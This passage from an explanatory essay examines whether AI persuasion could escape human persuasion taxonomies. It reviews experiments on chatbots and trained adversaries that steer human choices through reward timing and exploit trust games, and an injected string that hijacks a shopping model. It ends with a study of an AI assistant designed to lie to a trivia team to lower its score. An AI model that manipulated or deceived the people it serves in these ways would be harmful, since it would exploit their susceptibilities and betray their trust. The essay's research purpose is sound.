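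Together, the categories had a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, which is roughly like explaining 1.5 per cent of the variation. Given two dialogues, only one of which ended in a donation, a model using only the categories would correctly identify that one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding how positive and interested the other person sounded raised the pseudo-R² to about 0.08. The increase is not very surprising, since someone who sounds interested may already have half decided to give.

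Two individual strategies predicted donations better than the broad categories did. People donated in 33 per cent of dialogues with guilt induction and 56 per cent of those without it. They donated in 72 per cent of dialogues with reciprocity and 52 per cent of those without it. Both differences could partly reflect what the other person had already said. Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity begins "That's great!" and continues with an offer to match "your donation", which suggests that the other person had already agreed to donate. Persuaders may also turn to guilt when they are failing to persuade. When guilt first appeared early in a conversation, 46 per cent of people donated, but when it first appeared late, only 16 per cent did.

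The three models also disagreed about which dialogues contained guilt. One labeled 104 dialogues as containing it and the others labeled 35 and 36, with only 16 labeled by all three. Yet donations were about 23 percentage points lower in each model's set. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model's labels, but it could be consistent because all three models were picking out conversations with a reluctant listener.

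A weak association can mean that a strategy has little effect, or that the researchers measured it badly. Mistaken labels usually shrink the apparent effect of a strategy, because they mix conversations that used it with conversations that did not. Many of the labels were probably wrong, since kappa between pairs of models was between 0.38 and 0.54 for individual strategies. An expert approved 84 of 100 labels, but was reviewing labels a model had already assigned rather than coding the turns independently. Each turn could have only one label, even if it contained several strategies. Some categories were also too common to distinguish dialogues well. For example, appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 72 per cent of them.

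Experiments can avoid most of this problem by assigning the strategy in advance. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against participants' views on immigration in one study (1,862 people) and on politics in school classrooms in another (1,819 people) to test two theories. One holds that a message works better when it is tailored to its recipient. The other, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that people are persuaded more deeply and lastingly when they think hard about an argument.

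GPT-4 used one of four approaches with each participant in the treatment groups:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and tried to help participants persuade themselves.

Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase in that order, but they did not. Compared with control groups that read or chatted about board games, most treatment groups moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards GPT-4's position. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the persuasive conversation. Motivational interviewing, which the researchers expected to work best, was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The studies were large enough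 to detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, so any advantage they missed was probably small.

Argyle and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had varied its approach as instructed by converting everything it wrote to each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers representing the meaning of the text. Texts from the same approach clustered together, so the approaches differed. But when the researchers did the same with one-sentence summaries of the arguments, the clusters largely overlapped. GPT-4 had presented much the same arguments in different ways, and the presentation made little difference. A taxonomy that describes how a persuader presents a case could therefore miss the part that changes people's minds.

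These results are only limited evidence against persuasion taxonomies. Argyle and colleagues compared four broad approaches, not the dozens of specific strategies in a typical taxonomy, and each participant had only one short exchange. They tailored messages using demographic and political information, and more personal details might have made the tailoring more effective. The persuasive conversations also drew on participants' backgrounds, so the study did not test interaction separately from tailoring. Later work has compared more approaches, including the eight in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

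Bad labelling can't be the whole reason that categories predict so little. In the studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the experimenters wrote or chose the messages and knew which version each person had received. The average difference between versions was typically a correlation of about 0.10, which corresponds to 1 per cent of the variation. Knowing the category of a message therefore usually gives only a slight idea of how well it will work. This doesn't show that persuasion itself is weak, because two versions of a message can both be very effective and differ little from each other.

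### Removing the supposed cause

The strongest evidence for an explanation comes from removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. Flattery shows why this matters. It was the strategy most closely associated with success in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, but an AI persuader might compliment people because they are already starting to agree. To address this, the researchers looked only at the persuader's opening message and controlled for what the other person had said first. The odds of success were still about 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery.

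This makes it more likely that flattery has an effect, but Jones and colleagues say only random assignment could establish that it does. Flattery may not be essential, however. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet it still persuaded 83 per cent of people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

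*Just the facts* describes a more direct test. Earlier research had found that a conversation with GPT-4 could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. To find out why, this experiment compared eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when participants knew the AI was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade them. It disappeared only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. "Evidence-based persuasion" therefore passes the explanation test reasonably well in this case.

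The same category explains less in other settings. Science in Poland reports on experiments in which chatbots promoted candidates before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. When researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. Citing facts seems to account for most of the effect, but not all of it.

Researchers running these tests may remove more than they intended, because a chatbot that can't cite facts may also write more vaguely or sound less expert. They also need some idea of what to remove. With the button program, they could keep the number of rewards the same and shuffle their timing. If people then stopped favouring one button, the timing would be the cause, whether or not any taxonomy had a name for it.

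## Arguments over whether AI can find a strategy outside human categories

People who disagree about whether AI can find a persuasion strategy outside human categories often have different ideas of what would make a strategy new. A chatbot that compliments someone fifty times a day does something no friend would do, but compliments are a familiar tactic. If a program steers people by timing small rewards, the tactic itself is unfamiliar.

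### Four kinds of novelty

A strategy can be a familiar tactic used to an unusual extent. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) give the example of a doctor who encourages a patient to exercise. Months may pass between appointments, but an AI system could check in as often as works best.

A strategy can also put familiar tactics in a new order or combination. Ten tactics, each used once, have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and salespeople have presumably tried very few of them.

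Influence can also come through a new channel. Burtell and Woodside mention that the Thai government supports Thai restaurants around the world, hoping to improve people's opinion of Thailand. A taxonomy of messages has no obvious place for a restaurant, though the restaurant may work through an ordinary mechanism such as liking.

Finally, a strategy can exploit a susceptibility that nobody has exploited before. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 people who talked with chatbots about polarising topics. They concluded that the chatbots persuaded only susceptible people, partly through their trust in AI. Nobody could exploit that trust before AI systems existed, but one could argue that it is a form of the familiar susceptibility to authority.

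A taxonomy may still cover a strategy that uses known techniques in unusual amounts, in new combinations or through new channels. Fifty compliments still count as flattery, for example, although the label doesn't indicate whether the fiftieth works as well as the first. A strategy that relies on a previously unexploited susceptibility is a bigger problem, because the taxonomy may not include the cause of its effect.

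### New to the list, new to people or impossible for people

A strategy that fits none of a taxonomy's categories may still be one that people have used for centuries. Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen techniques, for example, include no category for simply asking. Some ways of building a taxonomy also exclude tactics that people overlook. When Jones and colleagues checked which of their candidate strategies coders could apply reliably, the human coders never marked three of them in 141 conversations.

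A strategy is new to people if nobody has used it before but somebody could once they knew about it. Other strategies are impossible for people because they demand more speed, memory or attention than anyone has. For example, an AI system might hold a million conversations at once and adjust each one based on the others.

A strategy can be beyond human ability and still fit a human category. If an AI system held a million conversations that consisted entirely of flattery, no person could carry out the same strategy, but any coder could label it.

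### The argument that existing categories are enough

The argument for the existing categories has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Influence works only through susceptibilities that the receiver already has.
2. Psychologists have catalogued the susceptibilities of people.
3. Every effective strategy therefore falls under a known category.

Few people state this argument so bluntly, but several writers defend something close to it. Cialdini's belief that his principles cover all or most techniques is close to the second premise. In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford discusses two large experiments on political persuasion and denies that there are "Words of Power" that unlock people's minds. He thinks language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that the risks continue the history of human persuasion. *Lies, Damned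 Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that language models will add little, since advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long worked on persuasion techniques.

An evolutionary version of the argument is that people whom any stranger could talk into acting against their own interests would presumably have left fewer descendants, so the easiest ways to manipulate people should have stopped working long ago. *Risks from AI persuasion* uses an argument of this kind to conclude that short interactions with untrusted parties should not easily change how people act in important matters. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly argues, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that people are good at working out whom to trust and are much too hard to influence.

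The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a receiver that responds to something must have been disposed to respond to it. It holds even when a sender creates a new susceptibility. A companion chatbot might spend months gaining someone's trust and then recommend a product, but it could gain that trust only because the person already tended to form attachments.

The argument withstands objections because its claim is so limited. It doesn't specify which susceptibilities a receiver has, and an AI receiver may have some that no person shares. At best, then, the argument shows that existing categories are enough when the receiver is human.

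For human receivers, the argument depends on its second premise, which wrongly assumes that human persuaders could notice and use every susceptibility people have. A salesperson notices that a tactic works only if its effect is large enough to stand out among a few hundred customers. A salesperson would miss an effect of one percentage point, but a company with ten million customers could measure it and profit from it.

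Vision research gives some evidence that calculations against a machine can reveal human susceptibilities that ordinary observation misses. Researchers can calculate slight changes to an image that cause a machine to misidentify it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes also shift what people see, though far less than they shift the machine's answer. This is only an analogy for persuasion, because misjudging a picture is very different from changing one's mind about immigration.

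*Strong uncontainability* compares predicting an AI's strategies to asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would not expect one to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. The physical laws it relies on already held in the tenth century, just as a person's susceptibilities exist before anyone exploits them. The entry argues that human psychology is a likely place for such surprises, because it is complicated, has many unknown pathways and has already produced surprising exploits.

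Defenders of human taxonomies can reply that psychology's categories are broad enough to include tricks nobody has seen yet. That is fair for categories like reciprocity, but a category becomes a catch-all if defenders widen it to fit every awkward case.

The evolutionary argument applies only to important actions and short encounters with untrusted parties. It doesn't cover trivial actions, such as pressing one button more often than another, or long, familiar relationships, such as a year with a companion chatbot. Stafford's evidence is also limited, because neither of the experiments he discusses was designed to find a strategy that had no name. In one, the researchers instructed models to use particular strategies, several of them from psychology, and in the other they used software to detect the models' strategies.

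### The argument that they are not enough

The opposing argument also has several steps:

1. The lists sample what people do.
2. An optimising system searches a wider space of strategies, under different limits of speed, memory and number of trials.
3. The best point of a wider space is seldom inside the narrower one.
4. An optimising system will therefore tend to find strategies outside the lists.

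Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates the general idea in *Cognitive uncontainability* with a chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, although they know it won't reach out and knock the board over. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us rule much out. Persuasion plausibly meets both conditions.

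Other writers compare human minds to software with security flaws. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* claims that any naturally evolved mind would have undiscovered "zero days", a term for software flaws that attackers can use before the makers know about them. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, likewise describes the human brain as a complex system full of vulnerabilities. *Slightly super persuasion will do* credits a friend with pointing out a weakness in the comparison, which is that people adapt to new exploits and push back, whereas software stays as it is until someone repairs it.

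The first step is mostly right about how researchers made the lists. But a list based on a sample of what people do can still describe how people respond, as Cialdini's principles do, so it can cover a strategy that was missing from the sample.

The second step is plausible for several reasons. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI system can write many candidate replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best, much as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. The system also doesn't tire, and it can adjust its approach to one patient using what happened with all the others.

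*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) gives a mathematical reason why extra search matters. In one version of its problem, a persuader chooses which public facts a receiver should take into account, so that the receiver's belief reaches a target level. This problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. With 50 facts there are 2^50 (about 10^15) possible selections. A person checking one per second would need more than 35 million years, while a computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 facts, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. A machine can therefore check far more selections than a person can and still cover only a tiny fraction of them, although shortcuts may find good selections without trying them all.

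The most persuasive selection of facts might surprise every campaign manager, but a coder could easily classify it as "framing", and a campaign manager could read it aloud. Much of what a wider search finds may likewise be new combinations that people could not have found but can easily name and use.

A system also learns only what works on the receiver it practises on, and those strategies may not work on people. Burtell and Woodside describe a program that learned the strategy game Diplomacy by playing against itself, without any human data. It exceeded human performance in a two-player version but did extremely poorly among programs trained on human play.

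The third step is partly a mathematical fact. If one set of strategies contains another, the best strategy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* gives an example using simulated choosers. A reward timetable fixed in advance is a special case of one that reacts to each choice, so the best reactive timetable cannot be worse than the best fixed one. The best reactive timetable drew 70 per cent of choices to the favoured option, compared with 64 per cent for the best fixed one. But the guarantee holds only if the system's model of the chooser is accurate.

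"At least as good" also leaves open the possibility that the best strategy is an ordinary one. The best way to get the salt at dinner is probably to ask for it. People have spent a long time keeping what works, so human strategies are not a random sample of what is possible. Sometimes a good idea even does better than a wide search. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) based the program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* on the idea that people are drawn to regularity, and it won an international contest to bias people's choices.

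### Does starting from human text prevent novelty?

Language models raise a further objection to the argument. They begin by imitating human text, and engineers often penalise them for drifting away from it. One common penalty has an exact consequence if training continues until the system can gain nothing more:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reward is the number of points by which a message shifts a receiver's stance, and the starting model writes some odd message a billion times less often than an ordinary one. The odd message becomes as likely as the ordinary one only if its reward is about 21β higher, because the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21. If β is 0.1, the odd message has to shift the receiver by an extra 2.1 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale, but if β is 0.01, it needs only an extra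 0.2 points.

The penalty lowers the reward for strange messages but does not rule them out. In practice, the bigger obstacle may be that a model will probably never generate a one-in-a-billion message during training, so the reward cannot reinforce it.

This objection gives good reason to expect most trained language models to stay close to human practice, at least in their wording. It is weaker against unusual plans made of ordinary sentences, since the starting model may readily write each sentence on its own. It does not apply to systems that never learned from human text, such as Dezfouli and colleagues' button program.

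### Stronger persuasion without new strategies

Much of the public debate is about how persuasive AI could become rather than whether it will persuade in new ways. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that there is no reason for persuasion to top out at the level of the best humans. If physics stopped anyone from running faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed. Instead, a few people are far ahead of the rest, and the same seems true of charisma, which suggests that how good the best human is depends on the size of the population, not on a fixed limit.

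Astral Codex Ten calls persuasion "a normal, non-magical human skill" and imagines an AI system a few steps further along a line that runs from a popular schoolmate to a good salesman to Steve Jobs. This is a decent argument against a hard limit just above the most charismatic people alive. It doesn't show how far persuasion can go, because each further gain could be harder than the last. It also doesn't predict a new kind of strategy, because the AI system it describes is only further along the same line.

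Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) also measures AI persuasion on a human scale, from the median person to people like Henry Kissinger and beyond. Despite experiments such as those in Hackenburg's *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Linch places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, because the systems' effects seem smaller outside the laboratory. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

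One can also be very worried about AI persuasion without expecting any new strategies. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that people's desires for romantic love, religious awe and a feeling of intellectual superiority already give a capable system enough to exploit. Conversely, the first strategy that falls outside existing taxonomies might have only a small effect, such as making people press a button slightly more often.

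### Three thought experiments

A person chooses between two buttons 100 times, and some presses produce a smiley face. Both buttons have the same number of smiley faces available, but an AI system has chosen when they appear, and the person comes to prefer the left button.

Smiley faces are a familiar reward in primary schools, and the number given here is not unusual. The channel is somewhat new, because the schedule contains no message, and the order of the rewards is certainly new. Whether the schedule exploits a new susceptibility depends on why it works. It may exploit the weight people give to first impressions, which psychologists already know about, or the attraction to regularity that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used. It may also depend on an unrecorded habit, such as giving up on a button after a particular sequence of disappointments. An observer could not tell which explanation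 was right by reading the schedule, and would have to change it so that only one still applied, then test it again.

The schedule is probably new to people. A teacher could follow a fixed version on paper, but would need a computer if every smiley face depended on a neural network's calculation from all the previous presses.

A resident tells a chatbot that she opposes a new tram line. Four seconds later, it replies with forty relevant claims about costs, accidents and journey times, each with a source she could look up.

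Any coder would call this evidence-based persuasion, with an unusual amount of evidence. A researcher with a free week could write the same message, so only the speed is beyond human ability. If the message would persuade the resident just as much if it arrived by post a week later, the speed is only a convenience for the sender. If it works only when it arrives immediately, she may be responding to an impression of vast knowledge, or to having no time to check anything before the next message.

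A message that makes forty checkable claims can persuade people who never check them. One resident might look up several claims and be persuaded because they are sound, while another might assume that anything with forty reasons behind it must be true. The same label covers both cases, although they involve different susceptibilities. Neither susceptibility is new, since debaters have long complained about opponents who make more claims than anyone can answer. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that AI will find strategies outside human categories.

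A shopper asks a language model to choose a kettle. One seller has added a string of jumbled characters to its product page, and the model now recommends that seller's kettle nearly every time. The string means nothing to the shopper and looks like a printing error.

The kettle example has a rough parallel in machine vision. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes an image containing a fluorescent orange curve that a neural network confidently classifies as a volcano. The kettle example uses ordinary text, but it exploits a weakness in the model that perhaps no person shares. The string is new to the list and, if a computer search found it, new to people. Although this example is the furthest from the human categories, it is also the easiest to carry out, because anyone can copy and paste the string.

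A defender of existing categories could say that this is a malfunction, not persuasion. O'Keefe's definition supports that reply because it requires a person who chooses freely. But the string is a repeatable way of making a chosen action more likely, and if the defender excludes every such case, the claim that all persuasion fits the lists becomes true by definition. A better reply is that the string may be an appeal to authority, if the model processes it much as it would process the words "recommended by experts". Researchers could test this by training the model to ignore claims of authority and then checking whether the string still works.

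### What would count against each argument

The claim that existing categories are enough covers every effective strategy, so one clear counterexample would refute it. For human receivers, this would be a strategy that reliably influences people more than a scrambled version does, and still does so after researchers have removed or blocked each susceptibility on the list. Researchers would also need to write down the categories and their limits before seeing the strategy, so that defenders of the claim couldn't stretch a category to fit. For AI receivers, a meaningless-looking string that passed the same test would be enough.

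The argument that existing categories are not enough is about what optimising systems will tend to find, so a single familiar strategy is only weak evidence against it, while a long run of them would be stronger evidence. To test this, researchers would have to reward systems only for outcomes, give them a wide set of possible actions and an accurate model of the receiver, and apply little or no penalty for departing from human text. If independent coders could still consistently name the strategies the systems found, and removing the named ingredient removed the effect each time, it would seem that people had missed little in the wider space. Familiar results from a system limited to ten listed tactics would not be evidence either way.

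## Adversaries trained to steer human choices

Researchers have met most of these conditions with adversaries, programs rewarded only when a particular receiver acts in a chosen way. Most of the programs in this section never learned from human text, so they start with no bias towards human tactics.

Some of the early receivers were programs too. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner had already practised for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The new blocker never stood up, but fell to the ground in a contorted position. Nothing stood in the runner's way, yet it moved so badly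 that the blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

Seeing the blocker usually helps the runner. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position, a normal blocker's success rose from 47 to 78 per cent. But against the fallen blocker, the runner that could not see it won 99 per cent of games. The sight of the blocker's body therefore caused the effect, and no persuasion taxonomy names this trick. The label "distraction" would fit, but it would fit equally well a blocker that flailed at random, which won less than 1 per cent of games.

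Retraining the runner protected it against this blocker, but a second round of training produced another blocker that beat it, this time by physically getting in its way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a similar result in the board game Go, where a trained adversary beats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat a range of superhuman programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same "cyclic" attack, which involves a ring of connected stones. The attack was new to people, but once a machine had found it, they could name it, copy it and recognise its variants.

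### A model of people to practise on

The button program that Dezfouli and colleagues built applies the same method to human receivers. Its simulated receiver is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 484 people from an earlier study and found that a summary of ten numbers worked best. After each press, the network updates these numbers according to which button the person pressed and whether it gave a reward, then uses them to calculate how likely the person is to press each button next.

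The adversary practised on this network in games of 100 rounds. In each round it could place a reward behind the left button, the right button, both or neither, and it earned a point if the network pressed the target button. It had access to the network's ten numbers, the round number and a count of the rewards it had already placed. Over the game it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each button.

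In the test on people, the network followed each person's presses instead of making choices itself. It updated its ten numbers as it did so, and the adversary could use them to estimate what that person would do next. The 157 people recruited online pressed the target button 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the simulated receiver. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that these people may have differed from those whose choices they used to fit the network.

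### Rewards that nobody sees

The rule assigns 25 rewards to each button, but people learn only whether the button they pressed gave a reward. The rewards they receive can therefore be very different from the equal numbers on offer.

Suppose the adversary places all 25 rewards for the unwanted button in rounds when a person is 90 per cent likely to press the target button. On average, the person will find two or three of them. If the adversary places the 25 rewards for the target button in similar rounds, the person will find 22 or 23 on average. Given what they have seen, it is sensible for the person to then prefer the target button.

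Dezfouli and colleagues describe the adversary as "burning" the unwanted rewards. They worked out its tactics by studying simulated games. In one game, the adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target button. Once the simulated person settled on that button, the adversary burned rewards on the other button and rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later with little effect on the person's choices. When the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

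Another simulated person tended to alternate. After trying the unwanted button and finding nothing, this person usually went back to the target in the next round. The adversary placed a reward behind the unwanted button in that round, when the person was unlikely to press it.

These descriptions are the researchers' interpretation of what the program did to a network. Nobody tested each tactic separately on people.

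Persuasion taxonomies are little help here because, although several include rewards, none has a category for timing. Research on conditioning, which studies how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, fits better. Researchers in that field call the move from constant to occasional reward "partial reinforcement". The field also includes the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which holds that actions that lead to satisfaction become more likely to recur. But *From choice architecture to choice engineering* points out that applying the law would mean putting every reward on the desired button, and that it provides no specific guidance when both buttons must have the same number of rewards. Conditioning therefore describes the strategy but predicts little about which timetable will work.

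Burning is harder to place in either field because it works through rewards that the person never receives. It may most closely resemble a press office publishing awkward figures late on a Friday, when hardly anyone will look. On this view, the mechanism is old, and the order of the rewards and the channel are new. But burning depends on predicting each of the person's choices, and a press officer could not predict one reader's attention from moment to moment.

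### Does the same strategy work on a different chooser?

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each button pays. After each press, it updates the estimate for the button it pressed:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. The algorithm usually presses the button with the higher estimate. A button's estimate changes only when the algorithm presses that button, so an estimate lowered by early rewards of 0 can stay low for a long time.

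The adversary exploited this with a different strategy. In the first half of the game, it placed a few rewards on the target and none on the other button, which was enough to keep the algorithm choosing the target in 70 to 80 per cent of rounds. Towards the end, it used up its rewards for the other button and rewarded the target more often to offset any that the algorithm found. The algorithm chose the target 73.4 per cent of the time.

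The researchers then swapped the two adversaries:

| Adversary trained against | Simulated people | Simulated Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The figures are the share of choices that went to the target, and all four come from simulations in which a network stood in for the people or for the algorithm. Each adversary lost most of its advantage over chance when tested on the other receiver, so most of each strategy's effect depended on regularities in how one kind of receiver chooses. The small effect that remained may come from burning, which should work to some extent on any receiver that sees only the results of its own choices.

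The gap also suggests that people do not learn from rewards as Q-learning does. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumptions behind many models of this type, in which a few running values both summarise past rewards and drive the next choice. Until psychologists settle how people learn in such tasks, nobody can say exactly which human susceptibility the adversary exploits.

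### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

In a second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, people had to press the space bar for one shape and hold back for another. Nine in ten of the 350 rounds called for a press. An adversary controlled only the timing of the rare "hold back" shapes and had no information about how the person was responding. The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order.

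The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. It could not put them all at the end, because a cluster would have put people on their guard. This strategy is hard to place in a persuasion taxonomy because nobody is persuaded of anything. The person wants to hold back and presses by mistake. It still counts as persuasion under the wider definition, but no listed category fits it.

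In the third experiment, people played the investor in a ten-round trust game and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return.

One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, made large repayments early on, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor put in only about a fifth of their money in the early rounds, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage them. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a trustee that made random repayments did.

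Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal. When a person invested 10 of their 20 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, which left both players with 20. When a person invested less than 5, no repayment could equalise that round, so this adversary also repaid generously in the early rounds to build trust, then evened out the totals later. Generous early repayments can therefore lead to either a fair outcome or exploitation, and a coder who labelled only the first few rounds could not tell which would follow.

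The exploitative strategy is an old confidence trick. Its early generosity fits both Marwell and Schmitt's "pre-giving" and Cialdini's reciprocity, and coders would probably agree when applying either label. Before training the adversaries, the researchers had 232 people play with random repayments, and people generally invested more after a larger one. Because the repayments were random, the generosity probably caused the increase.

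But people may have invested more because they felt they owed the trustee something, or because they expected the next repayment to be large too. Only the first is reciprocity. Researchers could separate the two by announcing the next repayment in advance, so that people would no longer have to predict it from past repayments. The strategy is new mainly in how precisely it matches each repayment to the latest investment.

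### Are these strategies generalised cognitive biases?

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the regularities the adversaries exploit are "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases", the systematic departures from ideal reasoning that psychologists have catalogued. In their account, the network learns people's biases from their choices, and an adversary can then exploit those biases without anyone having described them. They leave the connection between adversarial strategies and known biases to future work.

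Some of the tactics have familiar counterparts. The opening run of target rewards, for example, looks like an appeal to the primacy effect, the extra weight people give to first impressions. But an adversary steered Q-learning, a one-line formula with none of the usual human biases, at least as far as people were steered. Much of the effect may therefore require only that the receiver never sees the results of the options it didn't choose.

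The suggestion could also become a catch-all if any regularity that an adversary exploits counts as a generalised bias. A better test would be to build an artificial chooser that has only the biases on a given list, train an adversary against it, and try that adversary on people. If it steered them as well as an adversary trained against a network fitted to real choices, the list would be complete enough for this task. If it did much worse, the list would be missing something.

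### The Choice Engineering Competition

In 2019, *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced the Choice Engineering Competition, an academic contest that ran a version of this test. Dezfouli and colleagues took their button task from it. The organisers, Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein, wanted to know whether "choice engineers", who optimise rewards against a mathematical model of the chooser, could steer people better than "choice architects", who rely on psychological principles. They also saw the competition as a new way to compare models of choice by how well each helps its user shape behaviour.

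Entrants could submit a fixed timetable of rewards (the static track) or a program that reacted to each person's choices (the dynamic track). The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people and assigned more people to the entries that were doing well.

The winning dynamic entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), came from a psychological idea. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the team tried out timetables on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy feeling that they understand a pattern and will keep pressing a button to preserve that feeling.

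According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, RaCaS first rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before rewarding presses more often again. If the person tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only once they have committed to the target again. The program places rewards for the other button when the person is likely to be following the pattern, and saves the rest for the final rounds. Across two nearly identical versions, 262 people made 69.8 per cent of their presses on the target button.

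RaCaS therefore also burns rewards, a tactic its human designers built in by hand. The team's static schedules had already used it, placing unwanted rewards just after target rewards on the theory that people seldom switch after a success. This weakens the case that burning, one of the main tactics Dezfouli and colleagues observed in a trained adversary, is beyond human invention.

As expected, people found most of their rewards under RaCaS (about three-quarters) on the target side, so the other button seemed worse to them. The people who divided their presses most evenly found 28 rewards on average, and everyone else found 24.6. The average for the whole group was no better than random pressing would have earned.

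The organisers' conclusion favours the engineers. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a mathematical model that combines several tendencies, such as repeating one's last choice and following recent trends. Loewenstein (2025) concludes in the abstract of a talk that choice engineering was the most effective method. This conclusion and the RaCaS result seem to conflict, probably because they concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that both versions of RaCaS beat the best static timetable by an estimated 2 to 8 percentage points. In the static track, the RaCaS team's best timetable drew about 64 per cent of presses, not significantly different from the winner's result.

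| Strategy | Where it came from | Target choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | A program learned it against a network fitted to people's choices | 70% |
| RaCaS | People designed it around the appeal of regularity | 69.8% |
| The RaCaS team's best static timetable | People designed it around first impressions and hidden rewards | About 64% |
| The winning static timetable | People wrote a model of choice and optimised the rewards against it | Not significantly different from the row above |

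On this task, a strategy based on psychology and one found by a large search seem to have performed about equally well. RaCaS beat the static timetables, but that may be due more to its ability to react to each press than to the psychology. A learned adversary that could also react to each press did no better than RaCaS, as far as separate experiments can be compared.

The competition is also relevant to the explanation test. Dezfouli and colleagues compared their result with an even split of presses, but did not test the same rewards at shuffled times on other people. In the competition, every entry had the same number of rewards, yet some steered people much further than others, which is good evidence that timing matters. CATIE's success is also informative. In the organisers' earlier simulations, a timetable optimised for CATIE barely steered a Q-learning program, so if such a timetable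 works well on people, they are probably closer to CATIE than to Q-learning in the respects that matter here.

Why RaCaS works is less clear. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that people may like predictability or a sense of control, find correct predictions rewarding in themselves, or see the target as less risky because of the pattern. They did not test these explanations against one another. Persuasion taxonomies have no category for regularity itself, but businesses have long used something like it. A café's stamp card promises a free drink at a fixed interval, and airlines withdraw status from customers who fly with a competitor for too long.

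### Choosing when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied influence through conversation instead of button presses. Teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the players discussed their answers, then divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was honest and 75 per cent accurate for the first ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the last 15.

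The researchers designed the assistant to lie by siding with the player who had been most accurate so far when that player was wrong. The program worked out only when to lie, and it faced a trade-off because each lie the team discovered would reduce its influence later.

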